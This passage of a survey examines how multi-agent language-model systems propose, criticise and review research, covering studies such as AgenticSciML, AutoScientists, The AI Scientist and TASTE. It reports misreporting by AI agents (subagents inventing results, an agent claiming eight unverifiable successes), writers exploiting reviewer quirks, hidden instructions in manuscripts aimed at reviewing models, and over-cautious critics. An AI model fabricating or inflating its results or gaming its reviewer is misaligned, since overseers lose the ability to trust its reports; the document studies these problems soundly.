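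Interdisciplinary experts wrote the best but least varied proposals, while early-career groups wrote the most varied but weakest. Teams of mixed seniority did fairly well on both measures. Both matter to a laboratory that can test several proposals. If each distinct idea has a 20 per cent chance of success, a set equivalent to eight distinct ideas has an 83 per cent chance of containing at least one success, and a set equivalent to five has a 67 per cent chance. The smaller set would also reach 83 per cent if each of its ideas had a 30 per cent chance of success. A half-point difference on a language model's rubric is weak evidence about whether the better-written proposals are that likely to succeed.

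*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (Ueda, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a simple proposer-critic loop. GPT-4o-mini wrote, criticised and revised research ideas in ten designs, producing 100 ideas per topic in each. The second column shows how many ideas remained after a program removed near-duplicates. For the third, GPT-4 ranked each design's proposals together with those from the design with one self-critique, and 50 per cent means that each supplied half of the top ten.

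| Design | Distinct ideas | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| No criticism | 69% | – |
| One self-critique | 77% | Reference |
| Three critiques in parallel | 80% | 41% |
| Three rounds of critique | 85% | 52% |
| Four rounds of critique | 86% | 48% |
| Critic with a specialist persona | 76% | 55% |
| Proposer with a specialist persona | 81% | 45% |

Criticism by the same model made the ideas less repetitive but barely changed how GPT-4 ranked them. A specialist persona increased variety when given to the proposer but had no effect on it when given to the critic. This fits the analysis of sampling, in which the range of ideas depends on what the proposer is likely to write.

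These results need not contradict the collapse that Chen and colleagues found. In Ueda and colleagues' study, the agents in each discussion developed their own ideas over several revisions, with no leader or group to agree with. Revision also adds detail, so two versions of the same basic idea can pass the duplicate filter once their details differ.

The extra variety also took more computation. Four rounds take about nine steps (one draft, four critiques and four revisions), while the design without criticism takes one. With nine times as many drafts, the simple design would produce 900 ideas per topic. About 69 of its first 100 ideas were distinct, so it would need only 17 more distinct ideas among the other 800 to match the 86 from four rounds. Ueda and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their results don't show that criticism finds more distinct ideas than repeated sampling does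 with the same amount of computation.

### Debate against voting on an equal budget

Researchers have made such comparisons on questions with known answers. Du and colleagues found that debate beat voting, but their debating copies answered several times and each voter only once. When Huang, Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same number of responses, debate lost. Tran and Kiela (2026), cited in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026), likewise found that single agents outperformed multi-agent systems on questions with several linked steps when both had the same budget of thinking tokens.

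Much of debate's apparent advantage in accuracy therefore disappears when budgets are equal. However, voting is a poor benchmark for discovery because it returns the most common answer. If the model gives the right answer in 10 per cent of samples, at least one of nine samples will be right 61 per cent of the time, but the right answer will win an outright majority less than once in 1,000 trials.

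Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that selecting answers by pairwise comparison clearly beat majority voting on two mathematics sets when both methods chose from the same candidates. On the harder set, single attempts solved 48.8 per cent of problems, pairwise comparison solved 71.2 per cent, and perfect selection would have solved 75.0 per cent. Pairwise comparison used extra model calls to judge the candidates, so the two methods did not use equal compute.

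A fair control for a system that looks for new ideas would draw as many independent samples as the debate uses in total, then pass them through the same selector or experiment. Stechly and colleagues ran a comparison close to this on puzzles and found that repeated attempts checked by a sound program solved more problems than attempts guided by comments.

### AgenticSciML: debate followed by a measured score

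Jiang and Karniadakis (2025) report some of the largest gains for any system with a proposer-critic debate. Their system, AgenticSciML, designs neural networks for scientific computing, for example to solve the equations of fluid flow. The user describes a problem and how to score solutions. One agent turns this into a test program, which the user approves, and another writes a first solution with a single model call. The system then improves its solutions in a loop.

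At each step, the system chooses up to four existing solutions as "parents", always including the best-scoring one. Once there are more solutions than places, three selector models from different companies, instructed to include some weaker solutions with potential, vote on the rest. The selectors nearly always agreed on the first choice and often differed on the third. Keeping weak solutions helped on one problem, where every direct revision of the first solution made it worse but later revisions led to the best result.

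For each parent, a retrieval agent may add one technique from a library of 70. The proposer and critic also read reports on the parent and related solutions, and then debate for four rounds:

| Round | Proposer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Analyses the parent's weaknesses, without a plan yet | Challenges the reasoning |
| 3 | Writes a concrete plan | Looks for errors and missing details |
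| 4 | Writes the final proposal | Takes no part |

Delaying the plan until round 3 lets the critic influence the direction before the proposer commits to one. An engineer agent then writes the code, a debugger repairs it, and the system trains the network and measures its error. The system ranks solutions by this error rather than by the critic's judgment, so a misconception shared by the proposer and critic may waste an experiment but cannot make a bad solution rank as a success.

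| Problem | First error | Best error | Improvement | Solutions tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function with a jump | 0.283 | 0.00146 | 194 times | 16 |
| Poisson equation, L-shaped region | 0.0332 | 0.0000358 | 927 times | 17 |
| Burgers' equation | 0.045 | 0.00000402 | 11,169 times | 8 |
| Antiderivatives | 0.810 | 0.00121 | 669 times | 15 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.137 | 0.00878 | 15.6 times | 20 |
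| Flow behind a cylinder | 0.238 | 0.0232 | 10.3 times | 15 |

The first three rows use squared errors, which make improvements look larger. An 11,169-fold drop in squared error means the typical error is about 106 times smaller. Each complete run cost between $2.07 and $11.30 in model calls.

### Whether the critic deserves the credit

Jiang and Karniadakis attribute the gains to collaborative reasoning, retrieved knowledge and evolutionary search together, but comparison with their baseline cannot separate these effects. The baseline is a single attempt by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 Mini, both small models. The full system used different models as proposer, Gemini 2.5 Pro on three of the problems and Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok-4 Fast on the others. It also had a library of techniques, reports on earlier failures, and between 8 and 20 scored attempts from which to keep the best.

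The individual scores show how much the choice among attempts mattered. For Burgers' equation, two of the first three revisions were worse than the starting solution, and one of those had an error above 24. The system kept the successful branch because it had measured them all. For the flow behind a cylinder, one of the first revisions had an error of 0.024, so a single round of changes produced nearly all of the tenfold gain.

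The critic did contribute ideas. On the L-shaped region, it pointed out that the network was training on evenly spread points even though the problem was hardest at the inner corner. The winning solution drew 30 per cent of its points from a distribution concentrated there. But the debate and the result can be only loosely connected. The proposer had planned four components for this solution, and it won by a factor of 927 even though a programming error kept two of them at zero throughout training.

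The only ablation concerns the library, on the function with a jump:

| Library | Best error |
|---|---|
| Relevant technique retrieved | 0.00146 |
| No library | 0.00342 |
| Random technique retrieved | 0.0303 |

Without the library, the system still improved on its first solution about 83-fold. Random techniques were worse than none, because they led the agents into detours they later had to undo. This suggests that a fresh perspective widens a search only if it is relevant, and the same probably holds for a critic's objections. But each setting was run only once, and every run included the critic.

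Even a successful ablation would provide little evidence about copies, because the default proposer came from Google and the default critic from OpenAI. Two tests are missing, both with the number of scored solutions held fixed. Letting the proposer reason for four rounds without a critic would measure the value of criticism, and using Gemini in both roles would measure the value of having a different model as the critic.

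### The argument for different models

Even without that experiment, there is a strong argument for building discovery systems from different models with opposing goals. Testing can expose a false hypothesis, but neither a stricter critic nor a better laboratory will reveal a hypothesis that no agent proposed. Two copies given the same prompt have the same blind spots, so the second can't fill in what the first lacks. Two different proposers miss only the problems that both are blind to. If each is blind to 20 of 100 problems and their blind spots are unrelated, both will miss about four.

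The argument for giving agents opposing goals is that agents that try to agree can lose the differences they started with, which is called diversity collapse. Mixing models may therefore not help if the system rewards consensus. Copies can also agree because they share training, and scientists who mistake this for independent confirmation may stop searching too early.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that different models have unrelated blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes. A second model also uses part of the sampling budget. If one model finds a solution in 10 per cent of samples and the other never does, 16 samples from the first have an 81 per cent chance of including a solution, compared with 57 per cent for eight samples from each.

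The different model's role also matters. A critic from another model family cannot lower the proposer's blind-spot floor if it only accepts or rejects proposals. It has to suggest alternatives that the proposer takes up, or write proposals itself. In many mixed systems, including AgenticSciML in its default form, one model writes all the proposals.

Mixing models doesn't remove the effects of a group's structure. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison of role arrangements using groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the arrangements ranked in the same order. The ranking doesn't show whether the mixed groups produced more varied ideas overall.

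### What one model can do with separate contexts

The counterargument is that a blind spot depends on the whole proposal system, not only on the model. The first version of Sunkaraneni and colleagues' *Agentic Systems as Boosting Weak Reasoning Models* lists prompts, tools, retrieval, problem decomposition and the variety of proposers as other parts that a designer can change. An idea that one prompt almost never produces may be common under another. Opposed roles, private drafts and separate working groups may therefore provide much of the benefit at a lower cost.

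The best evidence for this comes from *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026). Nine agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, form teams around different research directions. Some propose experiments and others run them. They criticise one another's proposals on a shared forum before running the experiments, and they record failures so that no team repeats them. When a team stops making progress, the agents can form new teams.

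Gao and colleagues compared this system with Autoresearch, a single agent on the same model, on the task of improving the training of a small language model. From the standard starting point, the group of agents needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took the single agent 65. In a second test, both started from a program that the group had already improved. The group made seven accepted improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent made none in 100. One of the seven only remeasured the starting program. The first real change switched the order of two operations in the network, which the single agent never tried.

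A group of copies reached an idea that one agent had not reached in a similar number of experiments. This does not show that the idea was hard for the model to produce, since a fresh call with a different prompt might have suggested it. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, and a simple instruction to look elsewhere could have helped. The group also used more tokens, because the comparison matched the number of experiments but not the number of model calls.

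Unlike Jiang and Karniadakis, Gao and colleagues tested what happens without criticism. In one version of the system, the agents could not comment on proposals or results. In another, they worked in isolation, without even a shared record.

| Task and measure | Full system | No comments | Isolated agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-risk prediction for drugs (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
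| Communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Drug binding to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Language-model training (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full system performed best on all four tasks, which is fairly direct evidence that comments from copies of the same model can improve a search. Teams also learned about each other's near-misses through the comments, so criticism alone may not explain the gain. On two tasks, agents that shared results without discussing them did worse than isolated agents. Perhaps they all followed the current leader, consistent with diversity collapse, but four tasks are too few to establish this.

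Separate contexts can draw out knowledge that a model has but rarely uses, but facts missing from its training have to come from a retrieved paper, an experiment or another model. All nine agents in AutoScientists could see the results of real experiments, and a group that only talked would have lacked this source of correction. The success of AutoScientists therefore supports trying new prompts, private drafts and measured feedback before adding a second model family. If independent runs then keep returning the same ideas, a proposer from another family is worth part of the experimental budget.

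## Judging scientific claims and whole papers

The agents in AutoScientists could run an experiment and read off a score, but much of an AI scientist's output can't be tested that quickly. Instead, a language model usually reads the text and judges whether a medical claim is true, an idea is new or a paper deserves publication. Researchers test these verdicts by comparing them with known answers or expert judgement.

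### Claims that a critic may leave undecided

The benchmark *Propose, Critique, Falsify* (2026) tests whether multi-agent checking reduces the number of false claims that a system approves. It covers biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements of novelty, and runs five leading models. Its main measure is the false discovery rate, the share of approved claims that are false:

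false discovery rate = false claims approved ÷ all claims approved

This equals 1 minus the precision used earlier. The false acceptance rate has the same numerator, but its denominator is all the false claims in the test. The table shows both rates for a made-up example of 100 claims, 25 of them true.

| Critic | True claims approved | False claims approved | False discovery rate | False acceptance rate |
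|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every claim | 25 | 75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Approves most true claims and few false ones | 20 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Approves a single claim, which is true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers "uncertain" to every claim | 0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 0, undefined | 0 |

The critic in the last row approves nothing, so the share of its approvals that are false is undefined. Statisticians often set it to zero, which would give a useless critic a perfect score.

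Many of the benchmark's conditions ended up in that last row. Under the pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became over-cautious. They answered "uncertain" instead of risking a wrong verdict, and the number of true claims they failed to approve rose sharply. GPT-5.4 instead labelled nearly every claim valid, with a false discovery rate of 0.75. This rate reflects GPT-5.4's failure to filter claims rather than a preference for false ones, because a critic that approves nearly everything has a false discovery rate close to the share of false claims in the test. The same behaviour would score about 0.5 if half the claims were false.

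The same pipeline shifted different models in opposite directions, so the paper concludes that better pipeline design alone cannot remove these biases. Jin and Chen had found a similar dependence on the model in code review. A designer who changes the model behind a critic therefore has to measure the critic's error rates again.

Self-refinement raised the false discovery rate in every model tested, possibly because revision answers the objections without adding evidence. In the tomato example, the revised claim had correct arithmetic and a narrower scope, which made it easier to approve, but the radiator could still have caused the growth. Another possibility is that repeated questioning turns "uncertain" verdicts into "valid" ones. Counting how often each kind of verdict changed from round to round would help distinguish these explanations.

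An "uncertain" verdict can be the right one. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, point out that an unsupported conclusion can do more harm in science than no conclusion. Their system splits a claim into minimal conditions, checks each against the evidence and may abstain. Aletheia also abstains, to save experts' time. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on the consequences of following up true and false claims. Suppose that following up a true claim gains a laboratory three months and following up a false one loses it one month. In the table, the critic that approves everything and the one that approves nothing would both be worth zero, while the selective critic in the second row would be worth 55 months. A benchmark should therefore report both the share of claims a critic decides and its error rate on those claims.

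A critic that reads one claim at a time also misses how many other hypotheses the system has tested. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes how testing many hypotheses at one fixed threshold can push the false discovery rate far above the intended level. For example, a system might test 1,000 hypotheses, ten of them true, and report every result with p below 0.05. If it detects 80 per cent of true effects, it will report about 8 true findings and 50 false ones, a false discovery rate of 0.86, though each report may look sound by itself. Methods such as LORD adjust the threshold as results come in, but a faulty implementation can break the assumptions behind their guarantees without anyone noticing.

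### The AI Scientist and its reviewer

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that judges whole papers. It proposes a machine learning idea, searches the literature, runs experiments on a computer, writes the paper and reviews it. It works from code that people supply or, in a newer version, from a broad topic alone.

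Its Automated Reviewer runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. The prompt has the model act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue and includes the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The model writes five separate reviews of the PDF. In each, it lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and gives an overall score out of ten and a preliminary decision. In a final call, the model acts as an area chair, the person who weighs the reviews at a conference, and decides whether to accept the paper.

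In the newer version, the reviewer does not run on the same model as the agents that produce the paper:

| Task | Default model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and criticism of code | o3 | OpenAI |
| Experimental plans and code | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic |
| Choosing which experiments to extend, checking figures | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| Writing the paper | A reasoning model such as o1 | OpenAI |
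| Reviewing the paper | o4-mini | OpenAI |

The reviewer is therefore not isomorphic to any proposer in the system. But it shares a developer with the models that produced the ideas and the text, so it is closer to an intra-family critic of those parts. Only the experiments come from another model family.

Lu and colleagues compared the reviewer's verdicts with the decisions of ICLR, a conference that publishes both its acceptances and its rejections. Their first set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which o4-mini may have seen in training. A second set came from 2025, after the model's training data ended. Their human benchmark was a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two independent committees reviewed about a tenth of the submissions.

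| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, judged against the other committee | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. o4-mini matched people on this measure, which is the basis for calling the reviewer comparable to humans. But their errors were nearly opposite. The human committee rejected about half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while o4-mini accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected.

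For an AI scientist, accepting bad papers is probably worse than rejecting good ones, because the system can produce so many bad papers. If five papers in 100 deserved acceptance, a critic with o4-mini's 2025 error rates would accept about four of the five and 49 of the other 95, so only 8 per cent of the papers it accepted would be good. A critic with the human committee's error rates would accept about 19 papers instead of 54, though still only 13 per cent of them would be good.

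Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers. A committee with few places must also reject good papers, whereas the Automated Reviewer judges each paper separately. Both rows measure agreement with decisions, not whether the findings are true.

### Three papers at a workshop

Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers, with the organisers' consent, to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results in deep learning. The human reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, while the other two fell short. The organisers said the highest-scoring paper would very likely have been accepted, but the team withdrew it, as planned.

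People chose the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the ideas suited the workshop, that the code ran and implemented the idea, and that the format was correct. They didn't edit the papers. The result therefore shows what the system can produce when people choose from its output, but not how good its average paper is or whether its own reviewer could have made the choice.

The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions. If each of the three papers had that chance of acceptance, one or none would be accepted 22 per cent of the time, so the outcome is slightly worse than average but consistent with that rate. The team's own researchers judged that one paper met the workshop standard and none met that of the main conference, which accepted 32 per cent.

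### Using the reviewer to measure progress

The more ambitious claim is that The AI Scientist's papers are getting better. Lu and colleagues had the system write papers with models from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5. The Automated Reviewer gave higher scores to papers by newer models and to papers for which the system had run more experiments. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), an AI-drafted, human-edited summary from a co-author's institute, calls this "a scaling law for scientific quality".

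A reviewer's bias could produce this upward trend only if it grew as models improved. Equal leniency towards all papers would add the same amount to every score, and a preference for the reviewer's own text can't explain the whole rise, since the papers came from models of three developers. Writing style could cause a growing bias. Newer models write more fluently, and Ding and colleagues cite audits in which language-model reviewers overrated papers by language models, rewarded confident overclaiming and marked down statements about risks. Better prose could therefore raise the scores even if the experiments stayed as weak as before.

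Selection by language models may also contribute to the trend with more experiments. The system explores a branching set of experiments, and language models choose which branches to continue based on results, training behaviour and plot quality. With more branches to choose from, they may select better science, or only work that looks better to a language model, much as the top rating in Co-Scientist's tournament tends to rise with the number of entrants.

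Newer models probably write better papers, but these scores are not reliable evidence of how much better. The scoring was validated on conference papers, nearly all written by people, and o4-mini may judge machine-written papers differently. The workshop results can't be used to compare models, because all three submissions came from the same version of the system. A direct test would mix papers by old and new models, hide their origin and ask experts to score them. If the experts' scores rose as steeply as o4-mini's, the trend would be credible.

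The problem gets worse if the score is also used to select results or train the system. Ding and colleagues describe The AI Scientist's reviewer as a gate for selecting results worth keeping, and point to CycleResearcher, which trains a paper-writing model against a paired reviewer. The writing model may then learn to exploit the reviewer's quirks, as proposers trained against a fixed critic have done. A manuscript can also contain hidden instructions for the reviewing model. Measuring progress fairly requires at least one judge that was not used to select the work or train the system that produced it.

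### Two research runs that experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, wanted a closer reading than peer review gives. They note that when NeurIPS sent papers to two committees, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. So they gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers from the original studies to grade the agent's papers.

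One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far training can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was prepared for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, computing time for experiments and web access.

The agents could obtain four kinds of review. One came from a subagent that was given only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form, so it resembled the fresh-context critics described earlier. The other three came from outside tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and the commercial service refine.ink, for which each agent had one paid review. Only one agent used its paid review, although the instructions called for it.

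| Reviewer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Subagent (self-review) | Never an acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, mostly "weak reject" |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | Recommended accepting early drafts |
| The other two outside tools | Far more critical than the Stanford tool |
| Human expert, personas paper | 2 of 6, "reject" |
| Human expert, detector paper | 1 of 6, "strong reject" |

The subagent overlooked few of the faults that the experts considered most serious:

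| Paper | Expert's objection | Self-review's version |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits looked hand-picked | The traits were hand-picked and made the easiest possible case |
| Personas | Dense, hedged writing hid what the agent had done | One hedged block ran to 40 lines |
| Detector | A few failed signals do not prove that none would work | Six hand-designed statistics cannot rule out an advantage |
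| Detector | The work repeated parts of earlier papers | The result largely confirmed what researchers already believed |

The agents missed how much these faults mattered, listing them in the self-reviews among many small complaints and giving them about the same weight. "Weak reject" also suggests that a few repairs might save the paper, but the experts thought the choice of data and experiments was wrong from the start.

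The agents responded with caveats and narrower claims. Both had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither returned to them when the reviews stayed negative. The detector agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, each ending in a weak reject, and still had 59 per cent of its budget for model calls when it stopped. After its early detectors failed, it argued that no such detector could exist. The task required a paper, so the agent could not report that it had no result, and Kirgis and colleagues suspect that this encouraged the negative conclusion.

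When the reviews conflicted, both agents gave too much weight to the favourable one and cited the Stanford tool's recommendation in their final reports. Favouring positive reviews in this way can make additional critics harmful. If three independent critics each approve 30 per cent of bad papers, fewer than 3 per cent of bad papers pass when all three must approve, but 66 per cent pass when the agent may rely on any one approval. A loop with several critics therefore needs a rule for combining verdicts that the proposer cannot choose after reading them.

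Checks worked better when the agents could go back to the data. After an early self-review rejected the personas paper, the agent ran the stronger experiments required by the review, and a fair test against a rival method later overturned the paper's main claim. In five cases, subagents invented or misreported results, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, found the problem each time. Kirgis and colleagues could count only the cases they identified in the logs, so the detection rate is unknown. They found no hidden or falsified experiments in the final papers.

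The study can't show whether the AI reviewers can tell good work from bad, because both papers were bad. A subagent that rejected every paper would have had the same record, and the 15 rounds aren't independent tests because they covered drafts of only two papers. The two original human papers would make a useful comparison, since they address the same questions. If the subagent rejected those as firmly as the agents' papers, its correct verdicts here would be little evidence that it can judge quality.

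The experts also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team were already sceptical that AI would soon automate AI research. The team repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software. That agent found a real dataset in which the data shifted, whereas the earlier agents had mostly created artificial shifts. But it again produced no new contribution, and its reviewer again rejected the drafts. The team plans further runs on more papers and with newer models.

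### Choosing between research proposals

A critic that could recognise a poor direction before the experiments began might have saved both agents days of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this ability on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions that might motivate a project. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

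The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60 per cent of cases, and the others ranged down to about 41 per cent. Guessing on 92 pairs usually scores between 40 and 60 per cent, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues estimated human performance at 77 per cent by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion pair and checking how often the preferred proposal had the higher score.

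Human agreement is high partly because the test keeps only the clearest cases. Researchers agreed with one another on just 53 per cent of pairs before discussion and without a filter for confidence. Discussion and the filter together raised this to 68 per cent, and the required gap in scores raised it further. People might therefore have little advantage over the models on ordinary pairs.

Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48 per cent at low effort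 to 60 per cent at the highest, but it did not consistently help the other models.

A model that does well on other tasks may still do poorly on this one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this task.

Self-preference does not easily explain these results, because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair. A critic from another model family would not obviously do better, since models from eight developers all scored close to chance. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, report that several models share some preferences. Models chose what to study next in 80 comparisons from 19 machine-learning papers. Where they disagreed with the papers' authors, they often leaned towards scaling a method up or applying it more widely. If proposer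 and critic share that leaning, the critic will approve extensions of existing work too readily, even if different companies trained them.

The authors' choices are not correct answers either, as Trehan and Chopra stress, and the same holds for the researchers' preferences in TASTE. Ding and colleagues recall a study in which experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. When people later implemented ideas from both sources, the high novelty ratings did not carry over to the results. A critic that predicted expert preferences perfectly would still make such mistakes.

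Models improve much faster when a measured result corrects them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems and let them design one experiment after another. A model that matched an expert's score using half the expert's computing time on experiments received a multiplier of two. For the leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. TasteVal fixed the problems in advance and every experiment returned a result, so it does not test the choice of what to study, at which TASTE finds models have little skill.

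### What 24 systems let others check

If neither models nor people judge finished papers reliably, readers need to be able to check the work behind them. For their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues screened 125 candidate works and examined 24 runnable research systems in full, recording what was publicly available for each.

| Disclosed | Systems |
|---|---|
| At least one point at which a person intervenes | 21 of 24 |
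| Code | 20 of 24 |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 |
| How the system or its developers selected results | 16 of 24 |
| Random seeds or a record of the run | 9 of 24 |
| Any method for checking novelty | 9 of 24 |

A reader who has only the code can rerun the system, but language models and experiments vary from run to run. Without the seeds or a record of the original run, the reader can't tell whether a different result is due to an error or to chance. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code works.

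Nine of the systems run a closed loop, meaning that results determine the next step. Ding and colleagues call a loop externally validated only if the decision to revise a hypothesis depends on a source outside the system, such as a physical measurement. Seven of the nine loops, including The AI Scientist's, are instead mechanical, meaning that they repeat or adjust a step because of an internal metric, a benchmark score or an automated review. One more system has a closed loop according to its developers, but the public material does not show how the loop works.

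The remaining system, CAMEO, dates from 2020 and uses no language model. It searches for new materials and uses each physical measurement to choose its next experiment. ChatBattery does use a language model, and its developers synthesised the final candidate in a laboratory, but this test came too late to correct earlier steps. The organoid experiments likewise came after Co-Scientist had ranked its hypotheses.

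These categories depend on judgement. A second coder reclassified ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90 per cent of the entries for released material, but on only half of those for autonomy, the dimension that identifies closed loops. The count of nine is therefore less certain than the figures for code. The second coder worked from abstracts, which omit many details, so a full reading might have produced more agreement.

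Ding and colleagues also cite an audit of a research agent controlled only by its prompt. The agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, but the auditor could verify none of these successes. The false reports stopped once software blocked any claim that lacked the required evidence. This check still cannot reveal results the system discarded. For the eight systems that do not disclose how they selected results, a reader cannot tell whether a reported finding came from three attempts or three hundred, and so cannot estimate how likely it is to be false.
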